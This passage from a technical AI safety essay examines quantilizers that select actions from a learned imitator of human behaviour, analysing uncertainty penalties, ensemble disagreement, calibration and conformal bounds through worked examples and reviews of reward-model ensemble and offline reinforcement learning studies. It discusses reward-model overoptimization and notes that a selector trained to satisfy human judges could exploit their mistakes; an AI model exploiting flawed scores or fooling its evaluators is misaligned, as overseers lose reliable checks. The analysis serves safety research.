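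The method also requires the model to be calibrated on pairs. If an action never appears in the training data, the data don't directly determine either of its probabilities. A model that gave X a probability of 0.01 both times would report no uncertainty, and L would be 0.01. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which a model is right on average over all predictions with the same mean but wrong at particular levels of reported uncertainty. Suppose that among actions the model rates at 0.01, people take those with low reported variance 0.5% of the time and those with high reported variance 1.5% of the time. The overall average could be correct, but the selector would mostly keep the first group, whose probabilities the model overestimates. A model calibrated on pairs would not make this error. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies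 how accurately developers can measure and correct errors of this kind.

For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues offer a correction for miscalibrated models. Let y₁ and y₂ be two people's answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, let p be the model's probability of yes, and let h be the true probability, which nobody observes. Because the answers are independent, the average of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) in a given situation equals the squared error, (h − p)². Developers can average this product over a separate set of pairs and enlarge the model's variances where necessary. But the method needs a minimum standard deviation, which was 0.02 in one demonstration with a million pairs. Even if the variances need no enlargement, this minimum makes the interval at a 5% failure rate extend at least 0.09 either side of the estimate, so any action with an estimated probability below 9% gets a lower bound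 of zero. A minimum of 0.001 made the correction so large that the intervals became very wide.

Even with perfect calibration, the failure rate is an average over situations like those in training. In any particular situation, L is either valid or not. In the test with one input number, the pair model was overconfident outside the range of its training data. The theorems for calibrated models hold when a selector chooses among answers using the model's own predictions, but not when it uses other information about the situation. A utility score usually uses such information, and may favour an action in the very situations where people would avoid it.

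## How much error is removed and what utility is lost

A penalty on uncertain candidates reduces an imitator's overestimates, but it also reduces some estimates that were right. To find out whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, developers could run the same selector with penalties of different strengths and plot the remaining overestimation ratio among the actions it can pick, the true value of its choices, and how often it abstains. No published experiment seems to report all three for a quantilizer over a learned imitator. The closest experiments mostly report only true value, and most of them correct the utility score rather than the imitator's probabilities.

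### The three curves in the worked example

We can add a sixth action, E, to the five-action example. People take E 0.5% of the time, and take A less often by the same amount. The imitator estimates this correctly. E's measured utility and true value are both 20, twice those of D. The members of an ensemble assign fairly similar probabilities to A, B, C and D, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the log probabilities. Their probabilities for E and X, which are both rare, typically differ by a factor of ten.

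Suppose the lower bounds come from the log rule, with the imitator's probability as the geometric mean. Each extra unit of k then divides the bounds for E and X by ten and takes 26% off the others. At q = 0.02, filling the pool from the top of the ranking gives:

| Penalty k | L/H for X | Chance of X | Chance of E | Average measured utility | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50% | 25% | 13.50 | −492.50 |
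| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 2.5% | 9.98 | −40.62 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 9.15 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.025% | 8.82 | 8.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.0025% | 8.60 | 8.55 |
| 6 | 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5.84 | 5.84 |

For comparison, a quantilizer over H would average 12.45, and people acting without selection average 4.82. True value rises steeply until k = 4, where the bound for X is about right. After that, a stronger penalty only moves choices from D down to C, B and A. The selector does not abstain until about k = 13, where the bounds add up to less than q. At k = 14 it abstains 26% of the time, and if a human chooses in those cases, the average is 4.77, slightly worse than leaving every choice to people.

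### Good actions that look like errors

Even at its best, the penalized selector falls 3.9 short of the quantilizer over H. About three quarters of the shortfall arises because the penalized selector almost never picks E, which the quantilizer picks a quarter of the time. It avoids E because the ensemble disagrees about E exactly as much as it does about X.

No value of k can keep E and remove X, so the developers have to keep or remove such actions together. Picking X instead of D lowers utility by 1,010, and picking E instead of D raises it by 10. Keeping the group therefore raises expected utility only if errors like X make up less than about 1% of the group's probability, and in the example they make up two thirds.

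However, dropping a single good action loses only a limited amount of utility. A quantilizer can pick an action at most H(a)/q of the time, so the loss is at most H(a)/q times the action's advantage over whatever replaces it. For E, that is 25% of 12, or 3. If people took E only once in 10,000 choices, it would be 0.06. The good actions whose removal would lose a lot of utility are therefore fairly common, and more demonstrations can keep them from being dropped. A thousand demonstrations would contain E about five times and would probably not contain X at all, so imitators trained on them would have some evidence of how common E is.

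This reasoning is less reassuring for long texts, because almost every long text is rare, including the excellent ones. If many rare good texts together make up the top 2% of human behaviour, a penalty that removes them all also removes most of the benefit of selecting.

### Filtering the demonstrations first

The closest experiment with human demonstrators is Carey's test on three simulated tasks, in which a network imitated only the best-scoring human runs. The test did not penalize uncertainty or correct the imitator's probabilities or the score, but it shows what is lost by imitating only a small top fraction of runs when data are limited.

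Carey names two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The quantilizer has only a sample of human behaviour, and the network only approximates the runs it copies. At q = 0.01, the network had about nine runs to copy for the car task and about four for video pinball. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball, because the unmeasured part of the reward there could only lower the score. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task, and only at q = 0.01.

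*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) sets a separate cutoff for each situation. It trains an imitator of the recorded behaviour and a second model that predicts each action's long-term reward. For every recorded situation, it draws 100 actions from the imitator, sets the cutoff at the predicted reward that only a fraction q of them exceed, and keeps the recorded action if its predicted reward is higher. A final network then copies the remaining actions. The method uses the imitator's actions only to set the cutoff, so if the imitator overestimated X, the cutoff might rise and exclude some good demonstrations, but X would not be added to the examples.

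The paper also proves a lower bound on how much the final network improves on the demonstrators. The bound is the gain in *predicted* reward minus an error, and two parts of that error grow as the cut narrows. Apart from constants, they are

√(ε_Q / q) + ε_π(qN) × V / q.

Here ε_Q is the mean squared error of the reward predictions, ε_π(qN) is the error from imitating with only qN of the N examples, and V is the highest possible long-term reward. The first part follows from the quantilizer property that selection can make the squared error among the kept actions at most 1/q times its overall value. If imitation error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, the second part grows as q^(−3/2). Reducing q from 0.5 to 0.05 then multiplies the first part by about 3 and the second by about 32. A remaining term covers drift into situations the demonstrators seldom met, and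 Brandfonbrener and colleagues think the bound is often much too pessimistic about this drift.

In a small artificial problem with 50 random seeds, narrower cuts brought the network closer to the best policy on average but made its results vary more from run to run. The best cut depended on the amount of data. The researchers then tried four values of q, from 0.5 to 0.05, on simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour. Scores range from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. On one hopping-robot dataset, where the quality of the behaviour varied widely, filtering raised the score from 23.2 for plain copying to 94.6. On a more uniform dataset for a running robot, filtering raised it only from 41.9 to 50.6.

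These figures are for whichever q did best in the simulator. They are also indirect evidence, because most of the recorded behaviour came from trained agents and the predicted rewards came from the true reward, which had no hidden flaw like the one in X's score.

### Penalizing disagreement about the score

More experiments exist on ensembles of reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons between responses to predict which ones people would prefer. The reward model serves as the utility score. These experiments show how well disagreement within an ensemble can detect errors under hard selection, but they don't measure overestimation ratios, because correcting the reward model doesn't change the imitator's probabilities.

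*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest gains. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose one. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement. It supplied the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models and graded the final choices. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

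One study compared three ways to combine five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. A larger model's score served as the true score. With clean labels, all three methods beat the average single model by up to about 30% on that score. With noisy labels, the advantage was up to about 75%, but the true score began to fall under the mean as selection pressure increased. It didn't fall under the minimum or the variance penalty. Going from three models to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little in most cases.

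Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, at each of three sizes, and turned each into a reward model five times. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared their early training with ensembles whose members didn't. In one test, the selector chose the best of up to 64 summaries of an online post. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model of the largest size, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its early training, and 90% with one that didn't.

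Both ensemble figures are for the plain mean. The more cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller models on this task, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The two papers may differ because Coste and colleagues selected from 12,500 answers instead of 64, and because the cautious rules had the clearest advantage on their deliberately noisy labels. Neither result supports a single penalty strength for every selector.

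Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that no amount of penalty would remove, because all the reward models in an ensemble made them. When they used the ensembles to train a language model, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human data, and summaries doubled in length. Every reward model gave these outputs high scores, so disagreement stayed low.

The models in both studies are small by today's standards. Follow-up work in 2023 and 2024 reduced the computing resources that reward ensembles need, by using adapters or averaging the models' weights. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work covered only ensembles whose models share their early training, which are less effective than ensembles whose models don't.

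### Does pessimism cost more than it saves?

The fullest debate about the drawbacks of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. The agent usually learns a model of its environment and can exploit that model's mistakes, so most methods penalize actions with uncertain consequences. This pessimism corrects predictions of what an action will achieve, so it is closer to correcting the utility score than to correcting an imitator. Two papers from the same 2026 conference reach different conclusions about how much pessimism agents need.

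*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) begins with a choice between two slot machines. The record contains only plays of the first, which pays out half the time. An ensemble trained on this record is about ten times as uncertain about the second machine. An agent strongly penalized for uncertainty always plays the first, even if the second pays out nearly every time. An agent trained to do well on average across the ensemble tries the second machine briefly and then keeps to the better one. Over 100 plays, it earns slightly less than the penalized agent if the second machine is worse and much more if it is better.

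They then trained simulated robots without a penalty, using 100 learned models of each environment. They didn't ignore uncertainty altogether, because the agent stopped imagining a future once its uncertainty exceeded the highest level in the recorded data. Adding a penalty back, with everything else unchanged, produced the nearest thing in this literature to a curve of true value against penalty strength:

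| Penalty weight | Movement, D4RL (12 datasets) | Movement, NeoRL (9) | Robotic hand (3) | Mazes (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

On average, a penalty barely improved the score, and a strong one lowered it considerably. The comparison favours using no penalty, because the researchers tuned two other settings for the version without one and kept them for the rest. The effect also varied widely between datasets. With a suitable penalty, the score on one dataset for the hopping robot rose from 54.2 to 105.8, and on another from 24.5 to 48.2, but the two datasets needed different penalty weights. The version without a penalty also scored below the best pessimistic method on all four benchmarks, narrowly on the first (80.1 against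 83.6) and by a wide margin on the full set of mazes (28.8 against 64.9).

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, keep the pessimism but soften it. For each action, their method draws ten learned models of the environment, keeps the five that predict the lowest value, and averages those five with more weight on the lower predictions. Considering only the single worst model, they argue, is too cautious. Twelve of the D4RL datasets appear in both papers, so their scores can be averaged and compared:

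| Recorded behaviour (3 datasets each) | No penalty, Ni and colleagues | Softened pessimism, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| Medium | 79.7 | 93.1 |
| Medium, recorded during training | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| Medium and expert | 115.0 | 112.8 |
| All twelve | 80.1 | 81.7 |

The overall difference is small and comes from the hopping-robot dataset, where Lin and colleagues scored nearly twice as high with a penalty as Ni and colleagues did. This pessimistic result is somewhat more impressive because Lin and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, while Ni and colleagues tuned theirs for each one.

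But Lin and colleagues' results also show a loss of utility. On the mixture of medium and expert behaviour, the running robot scored 113.9 when keeping all five of five models, 106.4 when keeping the lowest five of twelve, and 95.5 when keeping the lowest four of ten. The other two robots also did best with five of five.

Findings on low-quality data conflict. Ni and colleagues found that heavy penalties significantly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets, because the good actions were missing from the data. Lin and colleagues conclude that low-quality data call for more pessimism, but their evidence is thin. On the three random datasets, putting more weight on the lowest predictions raised one score by 3%, left another almost unchanged and lowered the third by 5%. They were also adjusting a method that is always somewhat pessimistic, whereas Ni and colleagues compared heavy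 penalties with none.

Neither paper settles the question for a quantilizer, because both judge methods by average scores in simulations where an agent can recover from its mistakes. These scores reflect the utility lost to pessimism but would miss most of its benefit to a quantilizer. An agent that loses a few plays on the second slot machine can go back to the first, but an agent that crashes the market can't undo the crash. Ni and colleagues accept this limit and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. Their averages also come from only 120 test runs per dataset, and such a test would miss a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs 89% of the time.

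### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Choosing k by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest measured utility always leads to no penalty. In the worked example, measured utility falls at every step from 13.50 at k = 0, where the true average is −492.50. The same is true in general for a quantilizer that never abstains, because a stronger penalty lowers the caps L(a)/q on how often the selector may pick each action, and lower caps can't raise the highest score the selector can reach. Tuning k on measured utility is circular because the penalty is there to guard against errors in that same score.

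Changing q, the width of the cut, had a similar effect in Carey's car task. Measured reward rose as q fell, but the quantilizers' true performance was somewhat below that of plain imitation.

A second score is a useful check on the first only if its errors are different. Eisenstein and colleagues took the answers each reward model scored highest and scored them again with other reward models. Reward models that shared the first one's early training gave those answers much higher scores than those that didn't. The researchers also evaluated answers with two larger models. Scores from the one trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models showed less of the decline than scores from the other, which had not been trained on those comparisons. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have helped, because all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on new examples of the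 kind they were trained on.

The experiments above avoid the problem by using the true value, or a stand-in for it. Developers who could measure true value this easily would have little need for a quantilizer. Coste and colleagues picked λ = 0.5 for best-of-N selection because it did best according to the large reward model that represented human judgement, though many other values also worked well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues and Ni and colleagues tuned in the simulator, which is common practice in the field. Ni and colleagues list replacing the simulator for tuning as future work and suggest testing policies on the learned models of the environment.

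Even accurate grading of real outcomes can mislead if the harm is rare. Suppose the developers try each k on 100 choices and learn the true value of every one. At k = 2, the selector picks X once in 200 choices, so there is a 61% chance that X never appears. In that case, k = 2 would average about 9.1 and look better than k = 4, which averages about 8.6 without X. Telling k = 3 from k = 4 by the harm they cause would take thousands of choices, and some of those choices would be disastrous.

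Developers can instead tune the penalty using human behaviour, without outcome data. The lower bounds in the selector's pool add up to q, so if they are valid, people must choose an action from the pool at least a fraction q of the time. Developers can check this by computing the pool for each situation in a set of fresh demonstrations and counting how often the human's action falls inside it. The action at the cutoff counts in proportion to how much of it the pool includes. In the example with k = 0, the human's action falls in the pool 1% of the time, but valid bounds would require at least 2%. A thousand fresh demonstrations would therefore give about 10 hits instead of at least 20. If the bounds were valid, a count that low would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so developers could reject k = 0 without anyone having to pick X.

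At k = 1, however, people choose from the pool 3% of the time, so the penalty passes the test even though the selector still picks X once in 20 choices. The bounds for C, D and E are low enough to offset a bound for X that is a thousand times too high. Testing only the actions on which the ensemble disagrees doesn't help, because people take E often enough to offset the error in X's bound. This kind of count can show that a penalty is too weak for the pool as a whole, but whether k is large enough for X depends on whether the ensemble's disagreement about X is as large as its error.

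## Whether uncertainty estimates hold for rare actions

Most evidence on whether estimated uncertainty matches the real error comes from averages over ordinary cases. Rare actions are harder to check, and selection tends to pick the ones whose uncertainty is estimated badly.

### How many demonstrations a rare action needs

If people take an action with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n demonstrations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on p for an action that never appears. Showing that people take an action less than once in a million times therefore requires about three million demonstrations without it, all from situations in which people would be about equally likely to take it. Carey's 3,835 recorded runs of the hopping robot could only show that a behaviour missing from all of them occurs in fewer than about one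 in 1,300 runs.

A selector needs a lower limit, which counts can also provide:

| Occurrences in 1,000 demonstrations | Observed rate | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an action never appears in the demonstrations, they can't by themselves support a lower bound above zero on the probability that a person would take it. For a higher bound, the model has to generalize from other actions or situations. The inference may be right, but the demonstrations can't confirm it directly. Almost every long text is new, so almost every lower bound above zero for a long text depends on this kind of inference.

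### Calibration before and after selection

Suppose 10,000 candidates have equal lower bounds, and 99% of the bounds are valid. If the 100 candidates with invalid bounds have the highest scores, they fill the top 1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks one of them. In general, if candidates with invalid bounds have a share f of the total probability, selection can raise that share to f/q, just as it can multiply the expected harm of human behaviour by 1/q. With q = 0.02, f must be at most 0.1% to guarantee that no more than 5% of choices have invalid bounds.

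Selection comes close to this limit only if high scores and failed bounds tend to occur together. If they were unrelated, the bound would fail for about one in 100 chosen actions. But an action unlike anything in the training data may well cause errors in both the imitator and the utility function, so there is reason to expect some overlap.

Testing on fresh human demonstrations underestimates f, because they contain each action in proportion to H. In the five-action example, 10,000 new demonstrations would have a 99% chance of not including the harmful action X.

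### Sentences with known probabilities

Nobody knows H for real people, so measuring the overestimation ratio in the tail requires an artificial demonstrator. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a language model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as a language in which they could calculate the true probability of any sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones for 500,000 new sentences.

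The models gave most of the new sentences too little probability. Some of this is inevitable, because the log-ratio of model to true probability, averaged over sentences from the true distribution, equals minus the KL divergence and so can't be positive. More informatively, the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off.

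LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, to find where the missing probability had gone. The model trained on 30 million sentences overestimated the probability of the nonsense that many changes produced, even though it underestimated the probability of unaltered sentences that were equally rare in the artificial language.

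An imitator with the same fault would underestimate the probabilities of good rare actions and overestimate those of actions that people would practically never take. The evidence is indirect, since the altered sentences were random noise rather than harmful plans, and LeBrun and colleagues didn't test any uncertainty estimates. Researchers could use the same design to test them by training an ensemble on samples from a known model, computing lower bounds on the probabilities of candidates, selecting candidates with a flawed score, and counting how many of the selected candidates have lower bounds above their true probabilities.

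### High densities for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can assign higher probability density to images unlike its training data than to images like it. Choi and colleagues tried to correct this fault with an ensemble. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density for each image, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. New photographs of the same kind needed 3.464 bits per pixel value, while house numbers needed only 2.389, and fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in density. Images of a single uniform colour needed only 0.589 bits per value. Two other types of model also assigned higher density to house numbers.

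Averaging five Glow models with different starting weights gave nearly identical results. Nalisnick and colleagues offer an explanation for a simplified version of Glow. House-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so, by an approximate calculation, any setting of the model's weights should give them a higher density. Taking the minimum over an ensemble can't reverse a ranking that every member shares. Choi and colleagues' variance penalty did reverse the ranking for ordinary versions of the model, so the members of those ensembles must have disagreed about how high the density was.

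How often the model generates such images depends on how many of them there are as well as on the density of each, so it may rarely generate them even if each has a high density. The experiment shows that a model can be wrong about unfamiliar inputs by an enormous factor, but it doesn't show how often a selector that samples from the model would encounter them.

Another approach is to reject inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) found that this worked poorly for some pairs of datasets. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, no cutoff could reliably reject CIFAR-10 images without also rejecting new faces. The densities of the two datasets overlapped less under the other two model types, so success depended on the model as well as the images.

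### Ensembles that agree without data

The networks in an ensemble can make similar predictions even where they have no data. Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, fitted 32 networks to a small set of points from a sine curve, giving each its own bootstrap sample and starting weights. The networks still tended to make similar predictions far from the points, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low even where its predictions could be wrong.

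Their alternative, normalized maximum likelihood, adds each possible answer to the data in turn, refits the model, and records the probability the refitted model gives that answer. The prediction is these probabilities divided by their total. One extra point hardly changes the fit where data are plentiful, but where there are none, the model can fit almost any answer, so the prediction spreads across the possible answers.

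A spread-out prediction would be a poor lower bound for a quantilizer, because it gives every action some probability, including X. The sum of the probabilities before they are normalized is more useful, because a selector could abstain when it is high. This sum is close to 1 when the data determine the answer and can approach the number of possible answers when they don't.

Fu and Levine also compared the two methods on four design tasks. Their method scored 127.0 for the best of 128 superconductor designs, compared with 88.0 for an ensemble and 89.6 for a single network. But the ensemble was optimizing its *mean* prediction, so the comparison provides little evidence about the lower bounds discussed here.

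Larger models may disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, combined them into groups of up to twelve, and measured how much the groups' average predictions differed. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about images of house numbers, which were not in the training data, and became slightly worse at recognizing these images as unfamiliar. Averaging M models removes some of their random variation, so the standard deviation between groups falls roughly as 1/√M. With groups of nine, a penalty of k standard deviations would be about a third as large as with single models, but any error common to all 24 models would be unchanged.

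Kirsch suspects that a wide network acts like an ensemble of smaller ones. When he widened simple digit classifiers, the disagreement between them fell while their accuracy stayed about the same. They became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so the ranking of uncertain cases was preserved even though the amount of disagreement, which matters for a lower bound, shrank. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results for public language models are more encouraging, because disagreement fell more slowly than the remaining error as the models grew, at least on average.

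### Mistakes that different developers' models share

Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors, but many remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% across a set of 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across a set of 349 models it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing more accurate imitators might therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike.

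Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Even unanimous answers can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong, and on some of these they all gave the same wrong answer.

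Part of the cause is that some questions are hard for every model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model judged the same teammate. For several Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty alone predicted a factor of 3.8 to 11.2. Mixing different models removed the excess shared errors that came from copying one model, but not those that came from difficulty.

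These studies mostly count wrong choices, whereas a lower bound fails when a model gets the *size* of a number wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is closer, because it asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates, where errors can span orders of magnitude. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. If N estimates all have correlation ρ with each other, averaging them is worth

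N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.65, five are worth 1.49, and no number is worth more than 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that a similar ceiling applies to panels of language models that judge answers, if their errors are positively correlated and all the judges are alike in this respect.

To see what such a correlation would do to the minimum rule, suppose that imitators' errors in log probability follow a normal distribution centred on zero:

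| Actions out of 10,000 that every imitator overestimates | 5 imitators | 15 imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 310 | 0.3 |
| Errors with correlation 0.59 | about 2,000 | about 930 |

Tripling the number of imitators reduces failures a thousandfold if their errors are independent, but only by about half with the measured correlation. Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of how often people take rare actions. It could be lower if the imitators learned from different demonstrators, or higher if they were all first trained on similar web text.

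### Estimating a model's own rare outputs

Some recent methods can estimate probabilities far below one in 100,000, but for a model's behaviour rather than a person's. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew random inputs from a specified distribution and asked how often a small language model would rank a particular token first. They chose tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method had only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens ranked first even once.

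Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the bias this search introduces. Another type of method extrapolates from the model's internal activations. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n inputs yield n² artificial cases. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no example and returns zero, while recombination tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which wouldn't be available in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance make up a one-in-a-million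 event. This method was generally less biased, although recombination still did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates.

A quantilizer can usually compute P(a) for one particular text without these methods. They would help with a whole class of outputs, such as every text that reveals a password, or with the imitator's behaviour across many situations, but they can't determine H. If accident records gave the human rate for some harm, developers could compare it with the imitator's rate, but only for harms they had already thought of.

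The cautious choice is also to underestimate when setting a lower bound on the probability of a human action, whereas it is to overestimate when measuring a model's rate of harmful output. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This gives a penalty of 94.4 to an estimate 100 times too low, but only 3.6 to one 100 times too high. A score for a quantilizer's lower bounds should invert r so that overestimates get the larger penalty.

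### Training imitators to differ

If the members of an ensemble agree too much, developers can train them to disagree. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by learning which weights each should keep, rewarding both accuracy and disagreement. The ten disagreed nearly as much as separately trained networks, but they were worse than the original network at recognizing images unlike the training data. When he used a simpler method to split large vision models, the results were mixed.

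Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing doesn't identify which actions the ensemble overestimates. If an action never appears in the demonstrations, a probability of zero fits them at least as well as 0.01, so a strong enough reward can push one member's estimate to zero. This can happen for X, but it can happen just as easily for a good action that nobody demonstrated. The strength of the reward then acts like the penalty strength k, with the same loss of utility.

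Disagreement also fails as a safeguard if the selector finds even one high-scoring action that all the members overestimate. Developers can retrain the members to disagree about that action, but the selector may then find another.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses fresh data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, however poor the model is. To apply it to an imitator, developers take the probability P assigns to each action in a new set of demonstrations. They then set the threshold so that a share 1 − α of these probabilities are at or above it. If the next human choice comes from the same distribution, the actions at or above the threshold will include it at least about 1 − α of the time.

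This limits how often the set leaves out what a person would do, but not what else it contains. In the six-action example, which adds the rare but valuable action E, a set that covers 99% of human choices consists of A, B, C and D, so it leaves out X but also E. A set that covers 99.9% has to include E, which has an imitator probability of 0.005, and therefore also includes X, whose probability is higher at 0.01.

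The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration data, but after selection they no longer do. The standard adjustment weights each calibration case by its probability after selection divided by its probability before. For a quantilizer over H, no weight exceeds 1/q, and 1,000 demonstrations at q = 0.02 have an effective sample size of about 20. For a quantilizer over P, the weight for X is 0.5/0.000001, or 500,000. Developers can't calculate this weight without knowing H(X), and can't use it unless X appears in the calibration data.

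Developers can instead calibrate on the selector's own choices. They run the selector on past situations without carrying out the actions, and ask people to judge whether each choice is something people would hardly ever do. If they find no such choices among 300, the selector makes them less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. This bound holds however hard the selector searches, because people are judging the choices it made after searching.

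Judging a selector's choices also takes less data than checking human behaviour directly. A quantilizer over H with q = 0.02 picks X once in 20,000 choices, and about 60,000 judged choices without X would show that another selector picks it no more often. Showing that people take X less than once in a million times would take 50 times that many demonstrations. But the result applies only to the selector tested. If developers try ten penalty strengths on the same 300 situations and keep one with no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%. The judges must also be able to recognize X, and a selector trained to satisfy them could learn to exploit their mistakes.

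### Human answers for top-ranked actions

Developers can also collect human choices in the situations where the top-ranked candidates are uncertain, but this reduces the estimate for X slowly. In the five-action example, selection beats leaving the choice to people only once the lower bound for X is below about 0.000094. If the selector started from the imitator's estimate and reduced it only as far as the 95% upper limit allowed, getting below that threshold would take about 32,000 human choices, none of them X.

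It is much easier to start every lower bound at zero and raise it only when people choose the action. Suppose 2,000 people say what they would do in the situation from the six-action example. E should appear about ten times and D about 40 times, so their 95% lower bounds would be about 0.27% and 1.5%. X almost certainly won't appear, so its bound stays at zero. At q = 0.02, the selector then averages about 11.1, compared with 12.45 for a quantilizer over H and 8.55 for the best ensemble penalty in the earlier table.

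These limits need a correction for the number of candidates. With many rare harmful actions, one may turn up by chance, and a single appearance in 2,000 answers gives it a lower limit of 0.0026%. If its true rate is one in a million, that limit is about 26 times too high. Dividing the permitted 5% failure rate among 10,000 candidates lowers the limit to 2.5 in a billion, which is below that rate. The correction also lowers the limits for E and D to about 0.08% and 0.9%, and the average value to about 9.4.

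With this correction, there is at least a 95% chance that every bound is valid. In that case, the selector won't find a bound that is too high, however many candidates it searches. This guarantee doesn't depend on the ensemble's disagreement or on a model of human behaviour, but the answers must be independent and represent what the demonstrators would do. Showing people the top-ranked candidates would bias the estimate, because they might choose an action they would never have thought of themselves.

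The main obstacle is that situations and texts seldom repeat. No one would collect 2,000 answers for a single decision that one person could make. For long texts, developers would have to group the answers into types, such as "refuses the request" or "offers a refund". The counts would then bound the probability of each type, but the selector could still choose a harmful text of a common type.
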